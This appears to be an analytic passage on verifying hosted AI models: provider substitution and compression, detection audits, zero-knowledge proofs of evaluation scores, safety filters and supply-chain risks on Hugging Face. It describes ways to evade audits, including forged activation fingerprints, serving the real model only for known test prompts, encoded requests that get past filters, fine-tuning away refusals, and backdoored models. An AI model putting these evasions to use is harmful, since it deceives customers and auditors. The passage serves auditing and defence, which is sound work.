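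Hugging Face's *Hub API* shows what developers can look up about each provider. Its example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which five providers offered. Featherless AI had no figures, and the other four differed considerably:

| Provider | Longest text, in tokens | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second | Structured output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novita | 1,048,576 | $3.38 | 24.7 | No |
| Together | 512,000 | $4.40 | 40.1 | Yes |
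| Fireworks | 1,048,576 | Not listed | 45.4 | Yes |
| DeepInfra | 65,536 | $3.48 | 34.6 | Yes |

On these figures, the default would select Fireworks and ":cheapest" would select Novita, which doesn't support structured output (replies in a fixed format that a program can read). A 100,000-token contract would be too long for DeepInfra but not for the other three. The listing has no field for precision or the version of the software that runs the model.

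### Why the replies differ

Many providers compress models to save money. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller version needs fewer processors and usually runs faster, but rounding the weights changes some of its answers. Hugging Face's router may encourage compression, because it favors fast or low-priced providers and doesn't measure how compression changes the answers.

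A provider can also run the right weights badly. Before a language model reads a conversation, a chat template turns it into a single text, with the same markers between messages that the model saw in training. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to make Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, call tools as reliably in vLLM as it does on Moonshot's own service. The article recommends using only versions of Kimi K2 whose chat templates are newer than certain commits. A provider that still used an older template could have failed at tool calls even with the right weights.

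Some sellers appear to deliberately substitute a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that claim to give access to well-known models. One offered GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, but its replies differed statistically from those of OpenAI's service.

### Testing a provider from the outside

Anyone who can run the published weights can compare the model's answers with a provider's. Language models usually choose at random among likely tokens, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose that, on a question with two possible answers, A and B, the reference model answers A 70% of the time and the provider's version does so 55% of the time.

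A customer collects 100 answers from each. Even two identical models would rarely give exactly the same number of As, so the customer needs to know how much the difference varies by chance. The standard error measures this:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.068

The gap of 0.15 is about 2.2 standard errors. Identical models would show a gap that large by chance in about 3% of tests. With 30 answers from each, the standard error is 0.123, so the gap is only 1.2 standard errors, and identical models would show a gap that large by chance in more than a fifth of tests.

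In practice the customer won't get exactly 70 and 55 As. If the customer flags any difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, a common threshold, the test will catch this provider about 60% of the time with 100 answers from each and about 23% of the time with 30 from each.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the same idea to whole replies. They asked for continuations of 25 Wikipedia passages and collected an average of ten per passage from each source. Long replies are almost never identical, so the test lines up two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where they agree. It then computes a distance:

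average agreement within the reference replies + average agreement within the provider's replies − 2 × average agreement between the two sets

If replies agree at an average of 20 positions both within each set and between the sets, the distance is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If the average between the sets falls to 15, the distance is 10. The test flags a change if the distance is larger than chance would plausibly produce. In trials with models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked themselves, it detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case.

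In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each serving one company's version of one of four Llama models. Eleven (35%) differed from Meta's published weights, even though the researchers accepted both full and 16-bit precision. Perplexity failed with all four models and Amazon with three, while Azure, DeepInfra and Together passed every test. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together, but the researchers say they shared nothing with the company before publication. The results are more than two years old, so they are poor evidence about these companies' services today.

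A failed test also doesn't show why a provider's version differs from the reference. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the reference about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model, did. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the reference model's, possibly because of a different randomness setting.

### Partial substitution and compression

A provider could send only some of its requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to detect. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found that output-based checks don't reliably detect this or compression. Honest providers also use different settings, so a strict test will flag many of them.

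*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems by looking for individual replies that don't fit. Its program runs the claimed model over each reply and measures how unlikely the reply is under that model. It then adjusts the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, until the whole batch looks as normal as possible. This removes most of the effect of legitimate differences in settings, which change all the replies together. Replies from another model still stand out, and the program raises an alarm if there are too many.

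The researchers tried this test on 26 endpoints they considered honest, all available through OpenRouter, another routing service. It wrongly flagged each endpoint in at most 6.9% of audits. They then simulated providers that replaced a tenth of their replies. With 200 requests, the test detected at least 69% of these providers in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected none in the two combinations where the researchers compared the tests. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

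The method clearly failed in one case, when an older Qwen model from its developer's own platform replaced some of the newer model's replies. With long replies, the test caught at most 7% of cases, even when a quarter of the replies came from the older model. The false alarm rate is uncertain because the researchers relied on the providers' own descriptions and a short test to judge which endpoints were honest. If any of these providers were secretly cheating, some of the "false" alarms were correct.

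The test is also poor at detecting compression. Three Qwen endpoints that openly used 4-bit weights passed nearly every audit. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows that detection depends heavily on the prompt. With a prompt that allowed many plausible answers, 42% of replies from a small 4-bit model were detected. If a provider used that model for a tenth of requests, each request would have a 0.1 × 0.42 = 4.2% chance of detection. An auditor would need about ln(20) / 0.042 ≈ 71 requests for a 95% chance of at least one detection. With a more predictable prompt, only 6% of the model's replies were detected, barely more than the false alarm rate of about 5%.

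### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI tests whether other companies run its Kimi models properly. Its program sends a fixed set of conversations to a provider and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. The program checks whether the model calls a tool in the same situations and whether each call has the right format.

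Both checks are necessary. In the November 2025 results of Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls and Fireworks made 1,703. All of these calls had a valid format, so checking only the format would have missed the difference.

Moonshot later added more tests. Clauday's short news item *Moonshot ships KVV* lists six checks, including reading text in images, mathematics problems with long solutions, and programming. It says Moonshot built them after seeing odd benchmark results that turned out to come from faults in the providers' systems.

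These tests measure things customers care about, and a developer knows best how its model should behave. But Moonshot competes with the providers it tests and uses its own service as the standard. A dishonest provider could also recognise the published test conversations and use the full model only for those.

### Why exact comparison fails

A cooperating provider can supply better evidence by sharing its model's activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers the model produces while computing the next token. An auditor with the same weights can recompute these numbers and compare them with the provider's.

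However, an honest provider would usually fail an exact comparison, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 rounds the result from 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different graphics processors and programs add numbers in different orders, and the small differences carry through the rest of the calculation. They can change a token, after which the rest of the reply may also differ.

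*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a Qwen model's activations on an Apple M4 and on an NVIDIA graphics card. Only 1,240 of 3,584 matched exactly, so hashes of the two sets would have been completely different. When the NVIDIA card ran a compressed version of the model, only 29 matched. An auditor can therefore distinguish a change of hardware from a compressed model by allowing small differences in the activations and rejecting large ones.

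### Activation fingerprints

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) turns activations into a short fingerprint that tolerates rounding. It keeps only the largest activations, because rounding affects small ones more.

1. After every 32 tokens, the provider picks out the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer.
2. It stores them as a polynomial, a formula that gives the right value at each position.
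3. The auditor runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and finds the largest activations there.
4. It puts their positions into the provider's formula and accepts the reply if the values are close enough.

For example, if the two largest activations were 7 at position 3 and 11 at position 5, the provider could store the formula 2x + 1. It would send only 2 and 1, not the positions. The auditor would put 3 and 5 into the formula and get 7 and 11. The real method uses whole-number arithmetic with remainders to avoid rounding inside the formula. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 bytes for all the activations in that layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

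In tests on three fairly small models, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. Ong and colleagues chose the limits for an acceptable difference after studying the errors in their own experiments, so the method will probably make some mistakes on new hardware or models.

Checking a reply takes much less computation than generating it because, as with a proof, one pass over the finished text is enough. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of strangers' computers, reports that checking is up to 100 times as fast as the original work. The project can check a random sample of the results, reward valid ones and penalise invalid ones. Participants don't know which results it will check, so they have a reason to do all the work honestly.

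Wang and colleagues describe a way a provider could cheat and still produce matching fingerprints. The provider could write the reply with a small model, then run the large model over it once to produce genuine activations. The auditor therefore also has to check whether the large model would have chosen those tokens.

### Re-running by other parties

An activation check is only as trustworthy as the auditor. In VeriLLM, a public random draw selects other computers in the network to do the checking. To keep them from approving a result without checking it, each one must publish a commitment to its own activations before it learns which values the network will compare. The majority decides whether to accept the reply, and anyone caught cheating loses a deposit. A provider that loses the vote can ask a larger group to repeat the check.

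The network compares only a sample of the values, but a small sample is often enough to detect cheating. If a fifth of a provider's values are wrong, the chance that 20 randomly chosen values are all correct is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the system caught more than 99.9% of providers that used 8-bit compression and more than 99.8% of those that forged outputs. It missed fewer than 0.01% of cheating providers when it sampled 1% of the values, and 1.6% when it sampled 0.2%.

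Wang and colleagues report that verification takes 0.78% as long as inference, but their table lists 33 milliseconds for the re-run and 1,278 for the original inference, which is 2.6%. Either figure is tiny compared with the time needed for a zero-knowledge proof. But customers have to trust that most of the network's checkers are honest. Several of the researchers work for Gradient, so independent tests would be useful before anyone relies on these rates.

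### Who should test the providers

Hugging Face is well placed to do the testing. It has the published weights, already contacts every provider every six hours, and could make fingerprints a condition of listing. Most customers can't easily run a very large model themselves to get reference replies.

But Hugging Face also has reasons to avoid bad news about its partners. Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing* says the company charges the providers' own rates with no additional fees, but it requires providers to buy a Team or Enterprise plan and sells users subscriptions that include credits for the service. It also competes with its partners as a provider. If it dropped a popular provider, customers might get slower or more expensive replies. NVIDIA, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, may also care which companies receive the traffic.

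An outside group could run the tests from ordinary accounts with natural-looking prompts, so that providers can't recognise them as tests. Hugging Face could pay for the work and publish every result. Developers such as Moonshot could contribute tests without making the final judgment on their competitors.

Another possibility is to compare providers' answers with one another. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for Gaia, a network of independently run models. Validators would query every machine, flag those whose answers differ from the rest, and suspend or fine them. This needs no reference model, but if most providers compressed a model, validators would flag the honest one.

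People have to agree on what counts as cheating before anyone can punish it. Mei and colleagues count 8-bit endpoints as honest, while *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes an audit with the provider's cooperation, treats 8-bit precision as an attack on a customer who expects 16-bit. The hub could settle most such disputes by requiring providers to declare the precision, revision, chat template and software version. A provider could then legitimately sell a 4-bit version at a low price, but would be deceiving its customers if it declared 16-bit precision and ran the model at 4-bit.

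Hugging Face should publish the results but be slow to drop a provider because of them. If it tested 200 endpoints four times a day with a false alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about eight a day. Repeating the test would clear most of these, but it would not clear a provider with an honest but unusual setting. When Mei and colleagues left certain repetition settings out of their calibration, their test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits of short replies. A provider should have a chance to explain such a result before it loses its listing. Some operators have been quicker to remove providers. In the online discussion *Kimi vendor verifier*, a user called punkpeye, who runs the routing service Glama, says it removed all third-party providers because some were "obviously lying about their quantization", meaning compression.

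Until the hub tests for this, developers can name a provider in each request and test that provider on their own tasks. Organisations with a paid plan can also disable providers they don't trust. Naming a provider has a similar drawback to pinning a revision, because the router no longer switches to another company when the chosen one fails.

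## Third-party safety evaluations and filters for hosted models

Even if an inference provider runs exactly the model it advertises, customers need to know whether the model is good. Developers usually offer test scores as evidence. Anyone can repeat a test on a model with public weights, but if the weights are secret, customers have to trust that the score is accurate and that the developer tested the same model it now sells.

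*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to prove that a model achieved its reported test results and that customers are served that same model. Without such proof, a vendor could fine-tune a model to be safe and unbiased, report its test results, and then serve customers the original model because it performs better. The paper compares this danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

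### Proving a test score

Suppose a company sells a model that sorts job applications into "interview" and "reject", and claims that the model agrees with experienced recruiters on 920 of 1,000 test applications. With South and colleagues' method, the company could prove this without revealing the model's weights.

1. The company converts the model into a circuit, a list of simple calculations that a proof system can check. It publishes a hash of the weights as its commitment. It also generates a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
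2. It runs the model on the 1,000 applications in the usual way and records the outputs.
3. For each application, it makes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produce that output.
4. It combines the proofs into one attestation. Anyone can check that all the proofs are valid, that they all refer to the same weights, and that 920 outputs match the recruiters' decisions.
5. Later, a customer who doubts a decision can challenge it. The company then has to prove that the tested model gives the same output for that application.

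The simplest way to combine the proofs is to put them all in one archive. This reveals every output, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. It also lets outsiders look for problems the company didn't report, such as lower accuracy for women. To keep the outputs private, the company can add another proof that counts the correct answers and reveals only the total. Outsiders would then have to ask for a new evaluation to check for bias.

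Passing a challenge shows that the tested model would have made the same decision, but not that it actually made it. If the company secretly uses a cheaper model that agrees with the tested one on 95% of applications, a random challenge has only a 5% chance of exposing it. Customers would need 59 challenges for a 95% chance of catching the company. Challenges work much better on long texts, because two different models rarely write the same paragraph.

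### Models and proof times

South and colleagues tried the method on eight kinds of model, including these six:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Time to check it | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 715 KB |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 276 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
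| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

The time a proof takes depends on how many calculations the model performs, not directly on its number of weights. nanoGPT has a quarter of the image generator's weights but does four times as many calculations, and its proof took about 20 times as long.

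For a language model, one output is one token. At 46 minutes per token, a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions and one-token answers would take one machine about 32 days. The company could make the proofs in parallel, but each machine would need enough memory for the 219-gigabyte key. South and colleagues accept that the method was too slow for leading models.

Newer proof systems are fast enough to prove whole evaluations. At FlashProve's 110 tokens per second, proving 1,000 test questions of 1,000 tokens each would take about two and a half hours, even for a very large model. An evaluation also needs to be proved only once, however many customers rely on it, so slow proofs are much less of a problem than they are for chatbot replies.

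### What ZKMLOps added

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a program that organises such audits and works with different proof systems. In the paper's example, a bank must show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model. The commitment covers the weights and the circuit, including the circuit's settings and tables. The bank also proves that each input belongs to a set of test cases the regulator approved, so it can't substitute easier ones unnoticed.

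The largest model Scaramuzza and colleagues tested was an image classifier with 3.5 million weights. Its proof took just under eight seconds, about as long as the proof for a version with 0.4 million weights. This is surprising because the larger version does about 30 times as many calculations. They explain that the software pads all the circuits to the same size, a power of two. But rounding up to the next power of two should at most double a circuit's size, so padding alone doesn't obviously offset a thirtyfold difference in calculations. They ran each version only once, so somebody should repeat the test before anyone relies on these times.

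ZKMLOps does not prevent the Volkswagen problem by itself, because the bank could keep producing valid proofs for the approved model while using another one for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and suggest closing it with an attestation from a secure enclave, or with a chain of hashes that covers every input and output the service handles. With such a chain, the bank couldn't later deny having given a particular score.

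### What a proved score leaves open

A proof can establish that a model passed a test, but people still have to judge whether the test measures safety. Suppose a chatbot refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. Even if real dangerous requests resemble those in the test, the chatbot could fail on up to about 0.3% of them, or 3,000 in every million, at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers also look for requests that the test doesn't cover, such as those written in a rare language or spread over several messages.

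A proof of a test score may also leave out the grading. Multiple-choice answers are easy to check, but many tests use a second language model to judge free-text answers. In a sample configuration in Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, OpenAI's o3-mini grades the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. A complete proof of that score would have to cover o3-mini too, and only OpenAI has its weights. The tested model's developer could instead publish the proved answers and let other people grade them.

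A developer can also train its model on the test questions. South and colleagues point out that such a model would pass every check if the developer then served that same model to users. Evaluators can keep their questions secret and publish only a hash, which prevents them from changing the questions later. But the developer has to run the model on the questions to make the proofs, so it will know them afterwards. The evaluator would need new questions for the next model, or an enclave that hides the questions from the developer.

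Another option is to prove facts about the training data. ZKAudit, an earlier system described by Scaramuzza and colleagues, can prove properties of a model's training without revealing the data, and can be used to check for copyrighted material. A similar audit could check for test questions, though it would probably find exact copies more easily than reworded ones.

### Why results don't carry over to derived models

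Many models on a hub are adaptations of other models, and an evaluation tied to one model's hash does not cover its adaptations. Suppose an evaluator tests a chat model and publishes the result with the model's hash. One user then compresses the model slightly, which hardly changes its answers, and another fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Both adapted models have completely different hashes from the original, so nobody can tell from the hashes which one still behaves like the tested model.

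An adapter is a small file of extra weights that a program combines with the original model. It can change the model's behavior without changing the original file, so a check that only compares that file's hash with the hash of the tested model will still pass.

Fine-tuning can easily invalidate a good safety evaluation. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, removed most of the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten harmful training examples. Harmless training data also weakened its refusals, though less. A developer who adapts a model for customer service could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

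ZKMLOps treats every change as a new model. Even recalibrating the circuit invalidates the earlier proofs. This is the safe rule, but it means the publisher has to pay for a new audit after each correction. A fine-tuned model needs its own safety test. For a lightly compressed model, the original result is still a reasonable guide, and an evaluator can run both versions on the same prompts to see how often their outputs differ.

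### What publishers disclose

Most publishers on Hugging Face disclose far less than this. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 456,545 models that were ready to use in June 2024. Only 15.9% had evaluation results on their model cards, and 2.2% described risks or limitations. These figures exclude placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some tools insert automatically.

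The study also includes a closer analysis of models with published training data and known sizes. The abstract gives their number as 7,902, but the analysis used 7,092, so two digits were probably swapped. In this group, 7.9% of model cards described risks. The odds that a card described risks were about 2.5 times as high if it also had evaluation results, after adjusting for factors such as popularity and team size.

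The pattern was different among 789 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking whose first version ran from May 2023 to June 2024. Models with higher scores were less likely to have a description of their risks. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 53% lower odds of having one. For a model with the group's average chance of 8.7%, that means a drop to about 4.3%.

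Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that competition for high scores distracts developers from safety. This is plausible, but only about 69 of the 789 models had any description of risks, and the analysis included more than 20 other variables, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study also didn't assess whether the descriptions were accurate, and a single vague sentence about bias could count as much as a careful report.

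Many publishers may lack the time to evaluate their models. Individuals contributed about 88% of the 456,545 models, but Hugging Face's guidance for model cards divides the work among developers, social scientists and managers. An outside evaluator could evaluate the models instead if the hub displayed the results prominently.

### Evaluation results on Hugging Face

In February 2026, Hugging Face began letting anyone submit a test score for any model, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The score appears on the model's page with the label "community" while the submission is open. The hub also collects the scores for each approved test into a leaderboard.

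To get a "verified" badge for a score, the evaluator has to run the test on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect AI, an open-source testing program. The badge is good evidence that somebody ran the test. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes verified results as "independently verified", but the published conditions for the badge don't require the person who starts the test to be independent of the model's developer.

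The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers that collects evaluation results, uses a "verified" mark to show that an organisation submitted results through its own Hugging Face account, according to the group's *Get a verified checkmark*. A developer could get this mark for a score it had measured itself, or even invented.

Hugging Face requires evaluators to report only the test, the task and the score. They can add the exact revision of the test questions, but the documented format has no field for the revision of the model. If the publisher later replaces the weights, the old score may remain on the page, and readers won't easily see that it belongs to an earlier version. Adding the model's commit hash would be a simple improvement. Leaderboards show only base models by default, so people who choose a derived model may not find a score for it there.

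The same model can get very different scores on the same test. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* notes that evaluators have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The coalition attributes such gaps to different test settings. Its database records these settings for about 229,000 results, and its software can send scores to Hugging Face with a link to the full record. If a different score is already there, the software flags the conflict before submitting.

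So far, these tools are mainly useful for comparing models' abilities. The four tests that the coalition's software supports cover knowledge, science and mathematics, and Hugging Face's documentation uses the same four as examples. None tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests. According to Hugging Face's *Community Evals*, the feature won't stop developers from training on the test questions.

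### Filters before and after a model

A company that runs a model can add a filter model to make it safer without changing its weights. The filter reads each request before it reaches the main model, each reply before it reaches the user, or both. The company's software then blocks whatever the filter flags.

Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to classify conversations as "safe" or "unsafe". If it answers "unsafe", it also names the kind of harm, such as violent crime or self-harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, decides whether a text violates a policy written by the company using the model. A service for nurses could allow questions about lethal doses that a homework helper for children would block, and either company could change its rules without training a new model. OpenAI warned that a filter trained on many labelled examples can be more accurate,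 and that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning takes extra time and computing power.

Two filters help less than their separate error rates suggest. A filter that misses 10% of harmful requests and another that misses 20% of harmful replies would together miss only 2% of attacks if their mistakes were unrelated. But an attacker who encodes a request can ask for the reply in the same encoding, which may get past both filters.

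Users of a hosted service can't switch off its filters, though they may find ways around them. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out. The publisher could build a filter into the repository's loading code, but a user can delete it or load the weights with other software. A licence could require the filter, but the publisher would rarely find out if somebody ignored it. Refusals the model learned in training come with the weights, although fine-tuning can remove them.

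Evaluators need to say whether they tested the weights alone or a complete service. A model might refuse 70% of harmful test requests by itself, while its developer's service stops 98% with the help of filters. The 98% figure would mislead people if it appeared on the download page for the weights. It could also mislead people who use the model through another inference provider, which may have different filters or none.

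A provider could use a proof or an enclave to show that it runs a particular filter. This would take less computation than proving the main model's output if the filter is much smaller. Malicious customers have no reason to ask for such evidence, because they would prefer a service without filters, so a regulator or outside auditor would have to request it.

### Who pays evaluators and who admits them

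South and colleagues suggest that providers should pay for legally required audits and that users could pay for other challenges, with a reward if they expose a cheat. If a challenge costs $2 and one in 50 exposes a cheat, the reward has to be $100 for users to break even. South and colleagues' formula divides the cost by the chance that an audit takes place, but it should divide by the chance that the audit exposes a cheat. Users who challenge an honest provider always lose their $2, so few will check a company with a good reputation.

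Developers are the obvious party to charge for full safety evaluations, since they profit from good results. But if they also choose the evaluators, they can look for lenient ones, and evaluators who want more work have a reason to be lenient. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for someone else to assign the evaluators. Hugging Face could collect the money, but it also sells services to developers and might not want to upset large customers. Small publishers couldn't afford much, so the fund should cover widely used models first, whoever made them.

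Anyone with a Hugging Face account can currently submit a score without being admitted or licensed as an evaluator, but a new test needs Hugging Face's approval to become an official benchmark. The people who maintain a test can hide a model from the test's leaderboard if they dispute the model's results.

The developer has even more control over its own model's page. It can remove a disputed score by closing the submission. This protects developers from false results, but it also lets them remove an accurate finding that their model is unsafe. Developers should be able to reply to safety results but not delete them. Hugging Face or the test's maintainers could remove a result if the evaluator used the wrong model or made a technical mistake.

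Open submission works reasonably well for a mathematics score, because others can repeat the test and correct the score. Safety tests sometimes involve dangerous information that evaluators can't publish, so outsiders can't repeat them as easily. For these tests, it makes more sense to admit a limited number of evaluators and to check their work by giving them models with known faults. If the hub alone chose the evaluators, it could exclude its critics, so a body that also includes dependants and independent researchers should choose them.

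### Liability for a wrong pass

If a model passes a safety evaluation and then harms someone, the injured person may seek compensation from the evaluator as well as the developer. This has happened with medical devices. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified the French company PIP's quality system for breast implants, but PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from the certifier. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim in that case, while an appeal court in Paris found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

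A developer that swaps models after an evaluation deceives the evaluator in much the same way. It would be unfair to hold the evaluator responsible for a swap it could not detect, but it should be liable for careless work, such as testing the wrong revision or omitting failed tests from its report. For this to work, each report needs to state the model's hash, the test, the settings, and whether any filters were active. Someone who fine-tunes the model afterwards should be responsible for testing the result.

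Strict liability for evaluators would drive away volunteers and small research groups, who can't pay large damages or buy insurance against them. With no liability, a careless evaluator would risk only its reputation. One compromise is to require insurance from paid evaluators whose approval a law or contract relies on, and to hold volunteers liable only for deliberate deception. Hugging Face should be responsible for the accuracy of its badge. If the badge means only that a test ran on its machines, the model's page should say so next to the score, because many readers will take "verified" to mean that the model is safe.

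## Vulnerable and withdrawn models and what was built on them

A safety evaluation describes a model at the time of the test. Somebody may later find a fault in the model, or the publisher may delete it, after other developers have built products and new models on it. Hubs have few ways to notify the people who depend on it.

### How a fault reaches a derived model

When a developer fine-tunes a model whose pickle file contains malicious code, the code runs on the developer's machine as the training program loads the file. The program then saves the adjusted weights in a new file, which normally doesn't contain the code. The attack may seriously harm the developer, but it usually doesn't affect people who download the new model.

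A fault in the weights is much more likely to carry over, because fine-tuning starts from the old weights and often changes them only slightly. If DentalAI's toothfAIry misses cavities in children's teeth, a version that a clinic has adapted to its own scanner will probably miss them too, even if the weights are saved as safetensors.

An adapter exposes its users to malicious code as well as bad weights, because they also have to load the original model.

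### Flagged models in other people's code

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, measured how far models with reported security problems had spread. In January 2026 they collected the names of 16,977 such models from Protect AI's public database. Some contained code that could run when a user loaded the file, some had unsafe operations that could run during a prediction, and others had backdoors in their architecture, which make a model misbehave when an input contains a hidden trigger.

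The researchers searched GitHub for the exact names of these models. They also searched the code of Spaces, the applications that Hugging Face hosts for its users. To find derived models, they used the tag that lets publishers name the model they started from.

| Place | Flagged models that appeared there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
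| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Ancestry of other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One of the flagged models, a text-sentiment classifier from the account lxyuan, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Activepieces, an open-source automation tool, used it in a plug-in and distributed that code in container images. Other developers had fine-tuned the classifier into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

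The 22.1% measures possible exposure. A program that names a model may never load it, and the most frequently mentioned model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. The study also covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether developers ignored a warning or never saw one. Some flagged models are probably harmless, since Protect AI flags code whatever its purpose. On the other hand, the search missed private code, other hubs, and programs that build a model's name while running. The scanner also doesn't look for some faults, such as poisoned training data.

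The researchers then examined how 1,156 Python files used the flagged models. They identified 554 relevant loading calls and classed 553 as vulnerable. This is probably too many, because they counted a call as unsafe if the developer hadn't explicitly turned on a protection, and some of these may have been safe under the default settings of Transformers and PyTorch. The 48 calls in which developers had deliberately set trust_remote_code are stronger evidence of carelessness. None of the recurring code patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin.

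### Undocumented ancestry

The count of 419 derived models includes only those whose publishers named the parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have a named parent. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent to name. But if only 30% of the models derived from flagged ones have a named parent, the true number would be about 1,400.

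Even when a publisher names a model's parent, the name may not be enough to find it. In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Trevor Stalnaker of William & Mary and colleagues studied 760,460 models in July 2024. They found 16,477 cases in which a publisher gave the parent's name without its account. For example, "roberta-base" usually means a well-known Facebook model, but 39 other accounts had a model with the same name. Another 2,501 references matched no model on the hub, and 675 models were listed as their own parent. When a publisher renamed a model, the references to it on other pages didn't change.

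These errors add up over several generations. Stalnaker traced 53,151 chains of descent, which averaged 6.2 models each. A chain of six models has five links, so if publishers record 90% of links correctly, only 59% of such chains (0.9⁵) are complete. If they record 70% correctly, only 17% are complete.

Ordinary software has better records of its components than models have of their parents, because the installer uses the list of components to decide what to download. If a name on the list is wrong, the installation fails and somebody corrects it. A model still works when its card names the wrong parent, so nobody has to correct the card.

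Missing ancestry also hides licence problems. Stalnaker compared 274,104 pairs of parent and derived models and found different licences in 66,460 of them (24%). In nearly a third of these, the derived model had no stated licence although its parent did. Some licences allow new terms, so Stalnaker does not call the differences conflicts. But if the parent's licence bans commercial use and the derived model's page omits the ban, a company that builds on the derived model could break the licence without knowing it. Later models in a chain restored missing licence information in only 15.9% of cases.

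Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires the names of derived models to begin with the name of the original. Stalnaker found that 473 of 3,335 models under this licence (14.2%) had names beginning with "llama3". The actual compliance rate is probably higher, because a search for this exact text would miss a name such as "Llama-3-8B-medical".

Horwitz and colleagues can often identify a missing parent from the weights. Their program subtracts one model's weights from another's, squares the differences and adds them up. For example, a derived model with the weights 0.6 and 0.2 is at a distance of 0.01 from a parent with 0.5 and 0.2, but 0.74 from an unrelated model with 0.1 and 0.9. The program can't determine from distance which model came first, so it also uses upload dates. In 99.73% of the documented pairs, the parent had appeared on the hub first.

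In tests on three model families, the program chose the right parent for 79% to 85% of the models. That is accurate enough to decide whom to warn about a possible fault, but not to block models automatically. The same researchers found that half of the models with descendants had fewer downloads than their descendants combined. A hub that judged a fault's urgency only by the faulty model's downloads would therefore often underestimate it.

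### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

On 29 August 2024, the New York company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular 2022 image generator, from Hugging Face. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained.

Runway may have had another reason for the deletion. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION, an index of online images used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to sexual images of children. They also described this version of the model as the most popular for generating explicit images. A few days before the deletion, David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked Runway why the model was still public. Runway mentioned neither the report nor his question in its statement.

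Programs that requested the model by name, including applications hosted by Hugging Face, now got an error. Horwitz and colleagues counted 3,038 references to the deleted model from models derived from it.

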